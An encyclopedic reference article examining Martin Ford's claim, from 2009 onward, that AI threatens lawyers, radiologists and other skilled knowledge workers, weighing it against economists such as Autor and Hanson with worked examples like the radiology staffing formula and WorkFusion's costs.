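# Martin Ford's argument that white-collar and skilled jobs are vulnerable to AI

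## Ford's 2009 argument and the view of skill it opposed

Martin Ford is a software entrepreneur and futurist who writes about how automation affects work. He has a computer engineering degree from the University of Michigan and a business degree from the University of California, Los Angeles, and founded a software development firm in Silicon Valley. His four books include *Rise of the Robots* (2015), which came out in a new edition in June 2026. Since 2009 Ford has argued that automation threatens knowledge workers, people who work mainly with information and usually have higher education. In his view, lawyers, radiologists, accountants and programmers are at least as vulnerable as people who work with their hands, and in some cases more so.

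The argument dates from the recession of 2008–2009, when Ford (2009), in *The Lights in the Tunnel*, asked what would happen to an economy in which machines could do most ordinary people's jobs. He had assumed that economists would have a plan for this, but found that most of them considered lasting mass unemployment from technology almost unthinkable. Ford's case is easiest to follow as a reply to their reasons.

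### What most economists believed in 2009

Economists could point to the skill premium, the extra pay that educated workers earn over less educated ones. Ford reports that in 2006 the average American high school graduate earned $31,071, the average worker with a bachelor's degree $56,788, and the average worker with a graduate or professional degree $82,320. Workers with a bachelor's degree therefore earned about 83 percent more than high school graduates. Most economists attributed much of the gap to technology, which had raised demand for educated workers, and they expected it to keep doing so.

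In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) proposed an explanation for why computers should favour the educated, based on tasks instead of whole jobs. They call a task "routine" if a machine can do it by following explicit rules written by a programmer, as with record-keeping or repetitive assembly. A task is nonroutine if nobody understands the procedure well enough to write the rules, and this includes some tasks most adults find easy, such as driving through city traffic. They argued that computers substitute for workers in routine tasks but complement them in problem-solving and complex communication, making those workers more valuable.

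Their model fits in one line. With the letters slightly simplified, output is

Q = (R + C)¹⁻ᵝ × Nᵝ

where R is routine labour, C is computer capital, N is nonroutine labour and β is a number between 0 and 1. Routine labour and computers form a sum, so a cheap computer simply takes the clerk's place. Nonroutine labour multiplies that sum, so each additional computer makes an hour of managing or legal writing worth more. As computers get cheaper, demand moves towards people who are good at nonroutine work, and these tend to be graduates. When Autor and colleagues tested the model on American data for 1960 to 1998, it could account for 60 percent of the estimated shift in demand towards college-educated labour between 1970 and 1998.

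They list medical diagnosis and legal writing among the tasks that computers strongly complement, and janitorial services and truck driving among the manual tasks that computers hardly affect either way.

In response to concerns about workers replaced by machines, economists appealed to the "Luddite fallacy", the belief that new machines cause lasting, economy-wide unemployment. The Luddites were English textile workers who began breaking machinery in Nottingham in 1811. Parliament made machine-breaking a capital crime in 1812, and about twenty men were hanged over the next five years, according to The Globalist's *The Old Saga of Not Enough Jobs* (2004). Economists argue that machines let each worker produce more, which lowers prices. Customers then buy more of the product or spend the money they save on something else, and firms hire people to meet the new demand. ITIF (2013), an American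 technology think tank, called the error the "lump of labor" fallacy, the idea that there is only a fixed amount of work.

History seemed to show that automation does not cause lasting mass unemployment. In Marginal Revolution's *Productivity and unemployment* (2003), the economist Alex Tabarrok pointed out that if the Luddites were right, two centuries of rising productivity would have left nobody with a job. Among economists, dismissing the fear of automation had become almost a professional norm. The economist Larry Summers, in a forum transcript reproduced by the blog Ecological Headstand (2015), remembered learning as an undergraduate at MIT that people who feared automation were "a bunch of idiot Luddites".

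Ford agreed that the skill premium had been real for a couple of decades and that technology had always created new jobs, but he doubted that either pattern would last.

### The radiologist and the housekeeper

In Chapter 2 of the book, Ford compares a radiologist with a housekeeper and argues that the radiologist's job is easier to automate, despite the longer training it requires. A radiologist, a doctor who interprets medical images, trains for at least thirteen years after high school, with four years of college, four of medical school and five of internship and residency. A housekeeper needs no formal education.

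A radiologist's scans are easier for a computer to interpret than a housekeeper's surroundings. A scan comes out of a computerised device at a known scale and orientation. It contains no unfamiliar objects at odd angles, and often the task is to find the one thing that does not belong, such as a tumour. To tidy a home, which is far less orderly, a robot would have to recognise hundreds or thousands of objects, know where each one goes, and decide what to do with things it has never encountered. Ford gives the example of a pair of sunglasses on a table, which might be open, folded or half-folded, with the lenses up or down, turned in any direction, and perhaps tangled up with something else. A person puts them in their case without thinking. In 2009, building a robot that could do this reliably was a hard research problem, and Ford judged the housekeeper's job fairly safe for the time being.

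Partial automation is also much more valuable in radiology than in housekeeping. Software that reads only some of the scans saves money immediately, while a robot that clears away only some of the clutter is little use.

Autor and colleagues had also judged janitorial work largely beyond the computer's reach, so Ford's dispute with them is over the radiologist, because they considered diagnosis safe too. They relied on the philosopher Michael Polanyi's observation that people know more than they can tell. A doctor who spots a faint shadow may not be able to say what gave it away, and a programmer cannot write down a rule that nobody can state. Ford's main answer in 2009 was weak. He called it "a relatively simple matter" to program accumulated knowledge into an algorithm or put it into a database, but Polanyi's point was that people cannot state all of that knowledge. Ford gave a better answer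 a little earlier in the same chapter, where he mentioned neural nets, programs loosely modelled on the brain that were already used to recognise visual patterns. Autor and colleagues had noted in 2003 that neural nets had so far played little part in the computer revolution. The two sides therefore disagreed less about economics than about what software would be able to do next.

### Software, hardware and interface jobs

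Ford generalizes from the two examples to distinguish software jobs from hardware jobs. A software job is one that sufficiently advanced software could take over by itself, while automating a hardware job also requires a machine or robot. Ford uses "software job" as another name for knowledge work, so the person who holds one need not be a programmer.

Hardware jobs vary widely in how easy they are to automate. Repetitive assembly-line work is among the easiest. An auto mechanic's job is among the hardest, because engines come in thousands of varieties and states of repair, and a good mechanic diagnoses by sound and even by smell. Ford puts supermarket shelf stockers between the two. They work on smooth floors in wide aisles, and every item has a barcode. Ford also expected firms to change the surroundings to suit robots, for instance by designing cars for robot mechanics to work on. Autor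 and colleagues likewise note in a footnote that a controlled environment can make up for a machine's lack of flexibility.

"Interface" jobs fill the gaps between information systems that cannot yet communicate with each other. Ford's example is a mortgage application. Someone collects pay stubs, tax returns and bank statements on paper, copies them and faxes them to a bank, where a computer program probably makes most of the decision. Nearly all the labour is in moving the information. Ford expected common data formats, which let computers exchange it directly, to eliminate many of these clerical jobs without any advance in artificial intelligence.

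Ford saw offshoring, which means moving work to a country with lower wages, as an early warning sign for software jobs, and wrote that automation often follows it. American hospitals were already sending digital scans to India, where doctors earned as little as a tenth of an American radiologist's pay, and teams of Indian lawyers were researching American case law. The inference from offshoring to automation is weaker than it looks, because a job done over a network may consist of receiving and sending information, but a person at the other end still does the thinking. Ford's own chapter contains a counterexample. A factory could offshore skilled manual work by having someone abroad steer a robot by video, and it would do so because full automation was too difficult.

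Ford used chess to consider whether software could do the thinking as well. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, beat IBM's Deep Blue in 1996 and lost to an improved version in 1997. By 2006, Deep Fritz, a program running on two standard Intel processors, could beat the champion Vladimir Kramnik. The computer did this without creativity, by working through millions of possible moves and picking the best one, though most people would say that chess at this level takes creativity, at least within fixed rules.

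Ford then asked why law should be different. Thousands of American lawyers rarely enter a courtroom. They search case law, summarise it, review contracts for loopholes and suggest lines of argument. Ford expected software to take over finding and summarising cases first, initially helping lawyers and later replacing them. Strategy would be harder to automate, but he thought software might manage it by brute force, running through every known legal argument since Cicero. Employers would not care whether this counted as a lesser kind of creativity.

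The part about legal research is much stronger. A chess program can search millions of moves and rank them because the rules are complete and it can detect a win. A program that listed every known legal argument would still need a way to predict which ones would persuade a particular judge, and Ford does not explain how it would do that.

### Four claims that stand or fall separately

The chapter runs several claims together, and they are not equally well supported.

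Ford says that the length of a person's training does not predict how hard the job is to automate. Long training reflects how slowly people learn, whereas a working program needs no schooling and is easy to copy. The radiologist and the mechanic show that long training does not guarantee safety, but a couple of well-chosen cases cannot establish Ford's stronger claim, made at one point, that there is "little or no relationship" between the two. The book also weakens that claim by saying that doctors in general are probably safe for the foreseeable future. Ford told a CNET columnist that autumn that machines would only "eventually" do the jobs of people with lots of education (Matyszczyk, 2009, *The computer engineer who thinks we're doomed*).

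Automating software jobs requires no investment in machinery. A firm that buys specialised equipment may be stuck with it if the product fails, while software costs less up front and is easier to adapt. Ford concluded that the next wave of automation might well reach offices before shops and restaurants.

Ford expected automation to arrive in a "top heavy" pattern because high salaries raise the reward for automating. The average American radiologist earned more than $300,000, so replacing one would save far more than replacing a cashier. This incentive is real, but it indicates only how hard firms will try, not whether they will succeed.

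Finally, a job can disappear without any machine that matches a whole person, because very little of a person's hobbies, opinions and family life goes into their work. Ford was relying on what researchers call narrow AI, software that does one kind of thing well. Economists did not dispute this. Autor and colleagues also call it a fallacy to think that a computer must reproduce everything a worker does, citing cash machines, which took over much of the bank teller's job without being able to verify a signature or make polite conversation. But they argued that the remaining tasks become more valuable, while Ford argued that the payroll shrinks.

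### Does automating a fifth of the work remove a fifth of the jobs?

Ford's arithmetic is brief: automate 20 percent of the radiologist's more routine work, and one radiology job in five can go immediately. This is true if the number of scans stays the same. Suppose instead that software saves a share a of the hours a given amount of work takes, and that demand for the work grows by a fraction g. The number of workers needed then changes by the factor

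(1 − a)(1 + g)

The formula is this reference's illustration and is not in Ford's book. With a = 0.2 and no growth in demand, the factor is 0.8 and one job in five is lost, as in Ford's argument. If demand grows by 10 percent, the factor is 0.88 and 12 jobs in 100 are lost. If demand grows by 25 percent, the factor is 1 and no jobs are lost. With any more growth, hospitals need more radiologists than before. In general, the number of jobs falls only if demand growth, g, is less than a/(1 − a).

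This threshold rises steeply as automation increases. If software saves half the hours, demand has to double to keep everyone employed; at 80 percent it has to grow fivefold, and at 90 percent tenfold. So rising demand can easily protect a profession while automation is partial, but hardly at all once it is nearly complete. Ford's claim is weakest for the early stage, which the 20 percent example describes.

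In the same passage, Ford wrote that the United States needed more and more radiologists because doctors were ordering more scans, such as mammograms. He expected this growth in demand to slow as automation and offshoring advanced, but American demand for radiologists was still growing in the mid-2020s.

Automation can also increase demand by lowering the price. Tabarrok's example was the computer industry, where rising productivity cut prices so far that the industry grew. If labour were the only cost and customers got the whole saving, a 20 percent cut in hours per scan would lower the price by 20 percent. Demand would then have to rise 25 percent to save every job, which would leave total spending unchanged (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). Jobs therefore grow if cheaper scans lead people to spend more on scans in total, and shrink if they spend less. In medicine this effect is probably weaker, because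 insured patients rarely see the full price.

The same calculation applies to a whole economy. *Productivity and unemployment: the Dark Side?* (2003), a reply to Tabarrok on the Ritholtz finance blog, noted that the American labour force was growing by 1 to 1.25 percent a year and productivity by more than 4 percent. Output therefore had to grow by at least 5 percent a year to avoid losing more jobs. The blog's author expected productivity growth to slow eventually, but Ford worried that it would not.

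### Ford's answer to the Luddite fallacy, and Hanson's objection

A profession can shrink without harming the economy if others hire its displaced workers. Ford accepted that this had always happened, and he explained that cheaper goods left customers with money to spend, some of which went to labour-intensive industries. But this explanation assumes that machines remain tools that workers use and that the average worker can learn to operate them. If machines become workers themselves and the labour-intensive industries also automate, the economy reaches what Ford calls a tipping point, after which businesses meet new demand by buying more machines. On this account, the Luddite fallacy is only a historical observation. Ford accused economists who extrapolate from past data of being historians without knowing it, since an exponential curve looks almost flat until shortly before it turns upwards.

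If past data cannot count against the thesis, as that last argument holds, they cannot do much to support it either. Ford conceded that the book was a hypothesis that still lacked substantial evidence.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, was among the first to reply and, unusually for a critic, accepted Ford's predictions about the technology. *Economic growth given machine intelligence* (Hanson, 2001) had already modelled an economy in which computers first complement workers and raise wages, then get cheap enough to replace them and push wages down, as Ford predicted for legal software. On the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson rejected Ford's account of the consequences. Ford held that an economy of mass production must decline once machines have taken most people's wages, because workers are also the customers, and one rich person will not buy forty mobile phones. Hanson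 answered that producers could make other things for the rich. If labour's share of income falls, the share going to the owners of capital must rise, and their spending can sustain demand too. Hanson wrote that such inequality might be unjust or politically dangerous, but that it does not make production collapse.

Ford replied in *Response to Robin Hanson* by describing a rapid wave of automation in which frightened households stop spending and default on their mortgages, and he asked how the financial system would survive. Hanson agreed that a sudden change would be disruptive but denied that this proved anything about production. Hanson's argument is stronger for the long run, because income that does not go to workers goes to someone else. Ford's scenario plausibly describes a few bad years. Neither point affects the claim about lawyers and radiologists, who could lose their jobs even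 in a fast-growing economy.

The objection that does apply to Ford's argument came from two economists whom Hanson quoted to disagree with them. Tyler Cowen believed that machines would never outcompete people across the board. Arnold Kling thought that most human intelligence is tacit knowledge, which programmers cannot build from the top down; this is Polanyi's point again. Ford partly answered the objection in his reply to Hanson. He wrote that his argument did not need "true machine intelligence" and that theoretical physicists would keep their jobs, but that an economist who spends the day feeding data into forecasting models and writing formulaic reports might lose theirs.

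### Brakes and timing

Ford expected several obstacles to delay automation but not to prevent it. In a footnote on radiology, he named malpractice liability as one of them. Liability for misread scans is spread over thousands of doctors, whereas the maker of a fully automatic system would bear all of it. Ford thought that courts or legislators might remove this obstacle, and cited a Supreme Court ruling of February 2008 that shielded makers of approved medical devices from some lawsuits. He also expected trade unions to slow automation in other fields, along with the public's reluctance to share the road with driverless trucks.

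In the appendix, Ford considers how the argument might fail. It could be fundamentally wrong, in which case the economy would still provide work for nearly everyone in 500 years. Or it could be premature. Ford guessed that if the predicted trends did not appear, the most likely reason was that "I have gotten the timing wrong". This makes the thesis hard to refute, because a late prediction looks much like a false one while one waits. However, Ford wrote in the introduction that machines might approach the level needed for many routine jobs "within a decade or two", which means between about 2019 and 2029. The appendix also lists signs to watch for over the next 10 to 20 years, including worse prospects for college graduates.

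Hanson thought that even the general direction gave no cause for hurry. In *How To Survive a Robot Uprising*, a review of Ford's next book, Hanson (2015) reported asking experienced AI researchers how far their subfields had come in 20 years. A typical answer was 5 to 10 percent of the way to human-level ability, which implies that the whole distance would take two to four centuries at a steady pace. AI has since advanced far faster than that estimate allowed.

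## Machine learning enters the argument, 2010 to 2021

Two machines soon led Ford to conclude that his 2009 book had been too cautious. He had suggested that collision-avoidance systems might evolve "over time" into self-driving cars, and within a year Google had a car driving itself in traffic. In February 2011 IBM's question-answering system Watson beat two champions of the American television quiz *Jeopardy!*, whose clues cover almost any subject and often depend on puns. In *Rise of the Robots*, Ford (2015) admitted that he had underestimated the pace of progress.

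He also fixed the weakest part of the earlier argument, its reply to Polanyi's point about knowledge that experts cannot put into words. In the new book's fourth chapter, *White-Collar Jobs at Risk*, he answers that with machine learning, software derives its behaviour from data, so nobody has to write the rules.

### Learning a job from its records

Ford's everyday example of machine learning is the spam filter. People sort millions of emails into spam and legitimate mail. An algorithm finds statistical patterns that distinguish the two, then applies them to new messages. No programmer has to list every way of misspelling "Viagra", and the filter keeps improving as more examples arrive.

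Neural networks, which Ford had mentioned only briefly in 2009, now get several pages. He pictures one as rows of pop-up toys, each of which springs up if pressed hard enough and then presses on the toys in the next row. In mathematical terms, an artificial neuron takes inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, multiplies each by an adjustable weight w, and switches on if

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … > t

where t is a threshold. To teach a network to read handwriting, a programmer feeds it the image of a letter, and the training software compares the output with the right answer and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. After thousands of images the weights contain whatever the network has learned, and anyone can copy them to another machine. Ford cites an experimental Facebook system that could tell whether two photographs showed the same person 97.25 percent of the time, against 97.53 percent for human observers.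 Recognising a face is a standard example of something people can do but cannot explain.

Ford used Google's translation software to compare machine learning directly with rules written by experts. Google trained the software on documents that people had translated, starting with United Nations papers. In a 2005 government competition, it easily beat systems that language experts had tried to program with grammatical rules. Ford conceded that the software was still no match for a skilled translator.

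Ford then applied the idea to offices. Large employers already log emails, database queries and sometimes every keystroke, mainly to measure staff performance. These records also show what a worker did in each situation, so an algorithm can use them as examples to learn from. In November 2013 Google applied for a patent on a system that would study a person's past messages and write replies in the same style.

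Machine learning gave Ford a new test of which jobs are vulnerable. He wrote that "predictable" might be a better word than "routine". If another person could learn a job by studying a detailed record of everything its holder had done, an algorithm could probably learn much of it some day. Education does not enter into the test, as he told a radio interviewer in Knowledge at Wharton's *Rise of the Robots*. A radiologist's ability to spot a faint shadow on a scan is not routine in Autor, Levy and Murnane's sense, because no programmer can spell out its rules, but it is predictable in Ford's sense if the hospital has kept enough scans with their diagnoses. The new test also has a limit, because a record of what people did often leaves out why they did it.

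Ford described a second way knowledge work could disappear, which he thought was probably more important. Companies employ teams of people to gather information and present it to several levels of management. If software can predict sales or failures directly from the data, top managers need less of other people's experience and judgement, and Ford expected that eventually "there may be a single manager and a powerful algorithm". Analysts would lose their jobs because managers stopped asking for their analysis, even if no machine had learned to do it. Ford offered this mostly as a forecast, with little evidence that it had happened.

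### Journalists, lawyers and IT staff

The chapter opens with a news report of a baseball game played on October 11, 2009, in which the Los Angeles Angels beat the Boston Red Sox 7–6. StatsMonkey, a program built at Northwestern University, generated the report by analysing the game's statistics, picking out the decisive moments and describing them in prose. In 2010 the researchers founded the company Narrative Science and replaced StatsMonkey with a more general system called Quill. According to *White-Collar Jobs at Risk*, Quill produced a news story roughly every thirty seconds for clients that included Forbes. Kristian Hammond, a co-founder, predicted in 2011 that algorithms would write more than 90 percent of news articles within fifteen years.

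Quill needed a stream of data to write from, such as box scores or company earnings, so it could not replace a reporter who finds things out by asking people. Ford's description of Quill also doesn't involve software learning from journalists' past articles, so it is a poor illustration of his own mechanism. Narrative Science later concentrated on written summaries of business data. Ford had presented Quill as a potential rival to human analysts, but Salesforce bought the company in late 2021 and added the technology to its data-visualisation software, Tableau, which analysts use.

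Law fits the mechanism better. Before a trial, each side must search its own files for documents relevant to the case, and a large company may have millions. E-discovery software does much of this search and can often recognise a relevant concept even when the expected words are missing. Ford wrote that it had already eliminated large numbers of jobs for lawyers and paralegals, but he gave no count. Some firms still used recent law graduates, who sat at a screen pressing "Relevant" or "Not Relevant" for up to eighty documents an hour. Each click labels a document with the correct answer, which produces the kind of data used to train a learning algorithm.

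Ford's 2009 discussion of law had not explained how software would know which legal argument was likely to work. He gave a partial answer in *3 white collar jobs that robots are already mastering* (Jennings, 2015), an interview with the American broadcaster PBS. He pointed to "quantitative legal prediction", which estimates from past cases how likely a client is to win, and said that such algorithms could outperform even the most experienced lawyers. The answer was only partial because predicting a result is easier than finding the argument that would change it.

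IT staff lost work to cloud computing, in which companies rent computing power from huge shared data centres. Businesses no longer needed their own staff to look after servers. Facebook's repair software, Cyborg, let one technician manage as many as 20,000 computers, and a billion-dollar Apple data centre in North Carolina created only fifty full-time jobs. Roman Stanek, whose company Good Data analysed data for about 6,000 clients, said that each client had previously needed at least five people for the work, or 30,000 in all, and that he did it with 180. The comparison probably exaggerates the job losses, since some clients may have bought the analysis only because it had become cheap.

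Ford's most striking employment figures come from Wall Street. Employment at financial firms in New York City fell from nearly 150,000 around 2000 to just over 100,000 in 2013, while trading volumes and profits soared. But a financial crisis occurred in between, and Ford did not separate its effect from that of trading algorithms. *When Robots Run the Show*, a critical review in Truthdig, made a similar criticism of the whole book, arguing that Ford never convincingly showed that automation, rather than economic policy, was the main reason American jobs were disappearing.

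### Watson after the quiz show

Watson was Ford's most ambitious example. IBM's team gave it about 200 million pages of reference material and trained it on more than 180,000 clues from past programmes. For each new clue, it ran hundreds of search algorithms at once, ranked their answers by how well each type of algorithm had done on similar questions, and buzzed in only if its confidence was high enough. An earlier IBM system had answered about 35 percent of questions correctly in a much easier contest.

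Ford considered medicine one of the most promising uses. *White-Collar Jobs at Risk* says that by 2013 Watson was helping to diagnose patients and refine treatment plans at major hospitals, including the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas. MD Anderson shelved its project in 2016 after spending about $62 million, without bringing the system into clinical use. In 2018 the health news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations from a related product, Watson for Oncology. Doctors had trained it largely on a small number of hypothetical patients. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell most of its Watson health business to an investment firm.

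This damages Ford's judgment of the system's readiness more than his theory that machines learn from records. He had treated success in a quiz as a sign that the system was nearly ready for the clinic, and he was wrong. But the theory would predict trouble where records are thin. *Jeopardy!* supplied a huge archive of questions with known answers, while the oncology product had nothing comparable. Ford might have noticed this at the time, since his own test was whether a good record exists.

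### WorkFusion and the 40,000 records

WorkFusion, a New York start-up, offered large companies software that ran office projects with few in-house staff. The software split a project into tasks, automated what it could, and advertised much of the rest to freelancers on sites such as Craigslist. It checked their accuracy by slipping in questions with known answers. Its machine-learning algorithms also analyzed the freelancers' work to find more steps to automate. Ford pointed out that the freelancers were therefore producing the data used to train the software to replace them.

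One client had to keep about 40,000 records up to date. Its own staff had done this once a year at nearly $4 a record. With WorkFusion it updated them every month at 20 cents each. The yearly totals, which are this reference's own arithmetic, are

before: 40,000 × $4 = about $160,000
after: 40,000 × 12 × $0.20 = $96,000

The cost of an update fell by 95 percent, the kind of collapse Ford expected. The client responded by ordering twelve times as many updates, so its total bill fell by only 40 percent. Economists who expect cheaper work to create more demand for it could cite the same client, but orders would have had to rise twentyfold to keep spending level.

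Spending also does not measure hours of work. Freelancers may have earned much less per hour than the client's staff, so $96,000 could have paid for as many hours as before, or more. The figures show that in-house employees lost the work, but not how much human work was left.

According to WorkFusion, costs typically fell by about half after a year and by another quarter after the second. If that held here, and the quarter applies to what remained, an update would cost 7.5 cents and the yearly bill would be $36,000. The client would have to update every record about once a week to spend the original $160,000. Some clients might want that, but after each further price cut, they would need even more frequent updates to spend the same amount, and the extra updates would be less useful.

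All these numbers come from the company, directly or through Ford. American Banker's *A New Way to Outsource Bank Jobs* reports a similar claim from CrowdComputing, as WorkFusion was then called, that the price of a company profile for bankers fell from $3.50 to about 22 cents while quality rose from 80 to 95 percent. The usual alternative was outsourcing, and one firm had been using 3,000 people in India. By the time UiPath (2026) announced that it had bought the company, WorkFusion was selling AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks themselves, to check bank customers for signs of financial crime. This is the direction Ford predicted, but the sale does not show how many people the agents replaced.

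### Autor's reply: jobs are bundles of tasks

The fullest economic case against forecasts like Ford's is Autor's *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015), though it does not mention Ford. Autor argues that journalists and even experts exaggerate how far machines replace people because they overlook how machines make people more valuable. Most jobs combine several tasks, all of them essential, so when a machine takes over some, the value of doing the others well goes up.

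Autor illustrates this with the "O-ring" model, named after the cheap rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. A product is good only if every step in making it succeeds, so the probability of success is

q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

where each q is the reliability of one step. Suppose there are ten steps and a person does the last. If the other nine each work 90 percent of the time, all nine succeed together only 39 percent of the time, and raising the person's reliability from 80 to 90 percent improves the overall success rate by about 4 percentage points. If software raises the nine to 99 percent each, they all succeed 91 percent of the time, and the same improvement by the person adds about 9 points. A careful worker is now worth more than twice as much.

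Autor's real-world example is the bank teller. The number of American cash machines quadrupled between 1995 and 2010, to about 400,000, yet the number of tellers rose from 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010. Cash machines cut the number of tellers per branch by more than a third between 1988 and 2004. This made branches cheaper to run, and banks, helped by deregulation, increased their number of city branches by over 40 percent. Tellers spent less time counting cash and more time selling loans and credit cards. Autor warns against treating this case as typical, and notes that tellers shrank as a share of all workers. The number of tellers has since fallen well below 500,000, as customers moved to online banking.

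Autor thinks professionals are better placed than tellers. Professionals interpret and apply information, so cheap information makes them more productive. He argues that demand for health care, law, finance and engineering has more than kept up with the professions' rising output. Newcomers cannot quickly compete away the gains, because training takes at least five to ten years. But he accepts that computers replace many people who support the professions, including paralegals and research assistants, and that they have allowed firms to remove layers of middle management. He and Ford largely agree about those jobs.

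Hospital pharmacies show the appeal of the bundle argument and a weakness in it. In Jennings's article, a pharmacy dean in San Francisco says that dispensing machines free pharmacists to spend more time on patients, as Autor would expect. Ford replies that many pharmacists may keep their jobs only because the law requires their presence. At the same university's hospital, a teenager received 39 times the correct dose of an antibiotic. The computer had flagged the overdose, but it showed the same warning for a 1 percent excess, and staff who saw thousands of warnings a day clicked past it. People who spend their day watching a system that is usually right may become less reliable, whereas the O-ring model assumes that the human step stays as reliable as before when machines do the rest.

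Growth in high-skilled occupations slowed after 2000, and Autor admits that this is awkward for his account. He doubts that computers were the reason, because firms would then have been investing heavily in them. Investment in information technology in early 2014 was only 3.5 percent of American GDP, about the same as in 1995. Ford's chapter suggests that this measure may miss some automation, because a firm could rent 10,000 of Amazon's servers for about $90 an hour and automate a lot of work without buying much new equipment.

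### What survives if software can learn tacit skills

The other half of Autor's case is Polanyi's point about tacit knowledge. Autor lists recognising a bird from a glimpse and writing a persuasive paragraph among the tasks that resist automation for this reason. Ford answers that nobody has to tell a machine how to do a task if it can learn from examples.

Autor had anticipated this, describing machine learning as a way to infer tacit rules from data. He gave the example of chairs. No list of features separates all chairs from all small tables, but software can learn the difference from thousands of labelled pictures. He was less impressed by the results, however. He called the tools "uncannily accurate at times" but typically only so-so, and recalled that Watson, during its winning match, had answered "Toronto" to a question about American cities. He reported that some researchers suspected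 such systems would be right on average but miss the most important exceptions.

Ford and Autor drew opposite conclusions from Google's self-driving car. Ford saw it as a model for automating office work, in which software would build a detailed map from past data and then learn to handle deviations from it. Autor compared the car to a train on invisible tracks, because it relied on maps that engineers had prepared by hand and needed a human driver when the road did not match them. Driverless cars descended from Google's project now carry paying passengers.

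Ford was right about this part of the dispute. Generative AI now writes persuasive paragraphs on demand, and it learned to do so from examples. There is no longer much reason to think a skill is safe from automation just because it is tacit.

The argument from bundles, however, does not depend on Polanyi. A task may stay with a person because the law requires it, because a client wants someone to trust, or because nobody kept the right records, and automating everything around it can still make that person more valuable. Autor also doubted that employers could always separate the tasks in a mid-skilled job without a substantial loss of quality. Machine learning does not by itself refute either point, and it does not determine how much more of a service people will buy when its price falls. But both kinds of protection weaken as software takes over more of the bundle, for the reason the staffing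 formula gave. The remaining dispute is therefore about how much of a profession's work its records capture.

Autor moved some way towards Ford. In *The Robots Are Coming for Phil in Accounting*, a 2021 New York Times article by Kevin Roose, he said that much professional work mixes routine processing with judgement. Software had always fallen short at such work, he said, but with AI it was "much more in the kill path". The article also cites research in which workers with degrees were nearly four times as exposed to AI as those with only a high school education. Exposure means that AI could do or speed up some of a job's tasks, so the finding supports Ford's view of which jobs AI would affect but does not show that those jobs would disappear.

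Much of the office automation of that time was less advanced than Ford's mechanism. In *Futureproof*, Roose (2021) describes the rapid spread of "robotic process automation". Nearly eight in ten executives in a Deloitte survey said they had adopted it in some form. In its basic form, this software follows preset rules to repeat a clerk's steps across existing programs. It is closer to the automation of "interface" jobs that Ford predicted in 2009 than to a machine that learns a profession.

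### *Rule of the Robots* (2021)

Ford returned to the subject in *Rule of the Robots*, published in September 2021, a little over a year before ChatGPT. Garbarino (2022), an economist at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, reviewed the book favourably in *The artificial intelligence storm is upon us*. He says its central claim is that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and will spread into every part of the economy. Ford had already called information technology general-purpose in 2015, and he still concluded that earlier recoveries from automation are a poor guide to what will happen this time.

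Ford still counted radiologists and pharmacists among the exposed professions. He now gave programmers more attention because tools such as Facebook's Aroma could suggest code as a programmer typed, and he used this to question the common advice that learning to code guarantees a good career. Garbarino's summary went beyond the evidence by describing software that diagnoses with "flawless accuracy" and eliminates the radiologist's job. Ford had been more careful in 2015, when he wrote that it was easy to imagine machines doing almost all radiology "someday, in the not too distant future". Institutional Investor's *Robots Want Your Job* observed that he generally stopped short of calling a robot-run economy certain.

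Ford's main qualification is that some jobs are safe. According to Garbarino, Ford names three things that make work hard to automate: creativity, building complex relationships with people, and dexterity combined with problem-solving. He lists nurses, elder-care assistants, plumbers, electricians and mechanics as safe, much as he did in his 2015 interviews. But the first two criteria would also protect many professionals, such as a lawyer whose clients depend on her advice or a scientist with original ideas, so some people's work could be safe while others in the same profession are exposed. Ford no longer needed his sweeping 2009 claim that a job's safety has almost nothing to do with the training it requires.

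Creativity is an odd item on the list, because in 2015 Ford had cited software that composed music and designed circuits to argue that machines would probably soon devise legal strategies too. In 2021 he was still citing programs that paint and compose. He had good reason to hesitate over creativity, since prose, pictures and computer code were the first things that generative AI produced for a mass public.

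## Why Ford doubts that education and retraining will protect workers

If machines can learn professional work from records of it, sending more people to college may only move them from one threatened occupation to another. Ford had already reached this conclusion in 2009, in the appendix to his first book, where he compared the conventional view of education to a fence. The fence separates a garden, where people with degrees and training benefit from information technology, from a wasteland of insecure, badly paid jobs. The usual policy is to help people climb over. Ford objected that "the fence is going to move, and it may move very rapidly", so someone could spend years on education or training and still end up in an insecure, badly paid job.

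Ford predicted that new graduates would be the first to face unemployment, low pay and jobs that did not need a degree, because entry-level office work is the most routine. Poor prospects and high costs would eventually reduce college enrolment, especially among students from modest backgrounds. More school-leavers would turn to trades such as plumbing and car repair, displacing less academic people who might have suited the work better.

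Ford doubted, however, that the pay gap between graduates and everyone else would close, because he expected opportunities to shrink at every level of education. This makes his forecast harder to test, since a wide pay gap fits both his view and the economists'. A better test is whether graduates do worse than earlier graduates did.

### The "great reversal"

In a 2013 blog post, *Technology is Killing Jobs for Skilled, College Educated Workers*, Ford repeated these forecasts and wrote that economists were now finding hard evidence for them. He was referring to *The Great Reversal in the Demand for Skill and Cognitive Tasks*, by the Canadian economists Beaudry, Green and Sand (2013). They found that American demand for skill, after rising for decades, began to fall in about 2000, while the supply of educated workers kept growing. Highly skilled workers took jobs that less skilled people had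 usually done. Those people moved into jobs that required even less skill, and some left the labour force.

This resembles the crowding Ford predicted, but the proposed cause is different. Beaudry and colleagues treat cognitive work as building up a stock. Roughly, firms adopting a new technology need many skilled people to set up new systems, then only enough to maintain them. Demand for graduates can then fall even if software has taken over none of their tasks. So the paper supports Ford's description of what was happening to graduates more than his explanation for it.

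It also suggests why a degree can help an individual even if sending everyone to college fails as a policy. If graduates take jobs from non-graduates, each student gains by getting a degree, but more degrees do not create more jobs that need one. Ford made a related point about science and technology in 2015, citing a 2013 analysis which found that American colleges produced 50 percent more engineering and computer science graduates than found jobs in those fields. Some of the others may have chosen better-paid work elsewhere, so not all of them necessarily failed to find a job in their field.

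### Racing with the machines

Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, were more hopeful and advised people to "race with the machines" instead of against them. People and computers are good at different things, so someone who uses a computer well may outperform both an unaided expert and the computer alone. But Brynjolfsson and McAfee warned that workers with only ordinary skills could fall behind.

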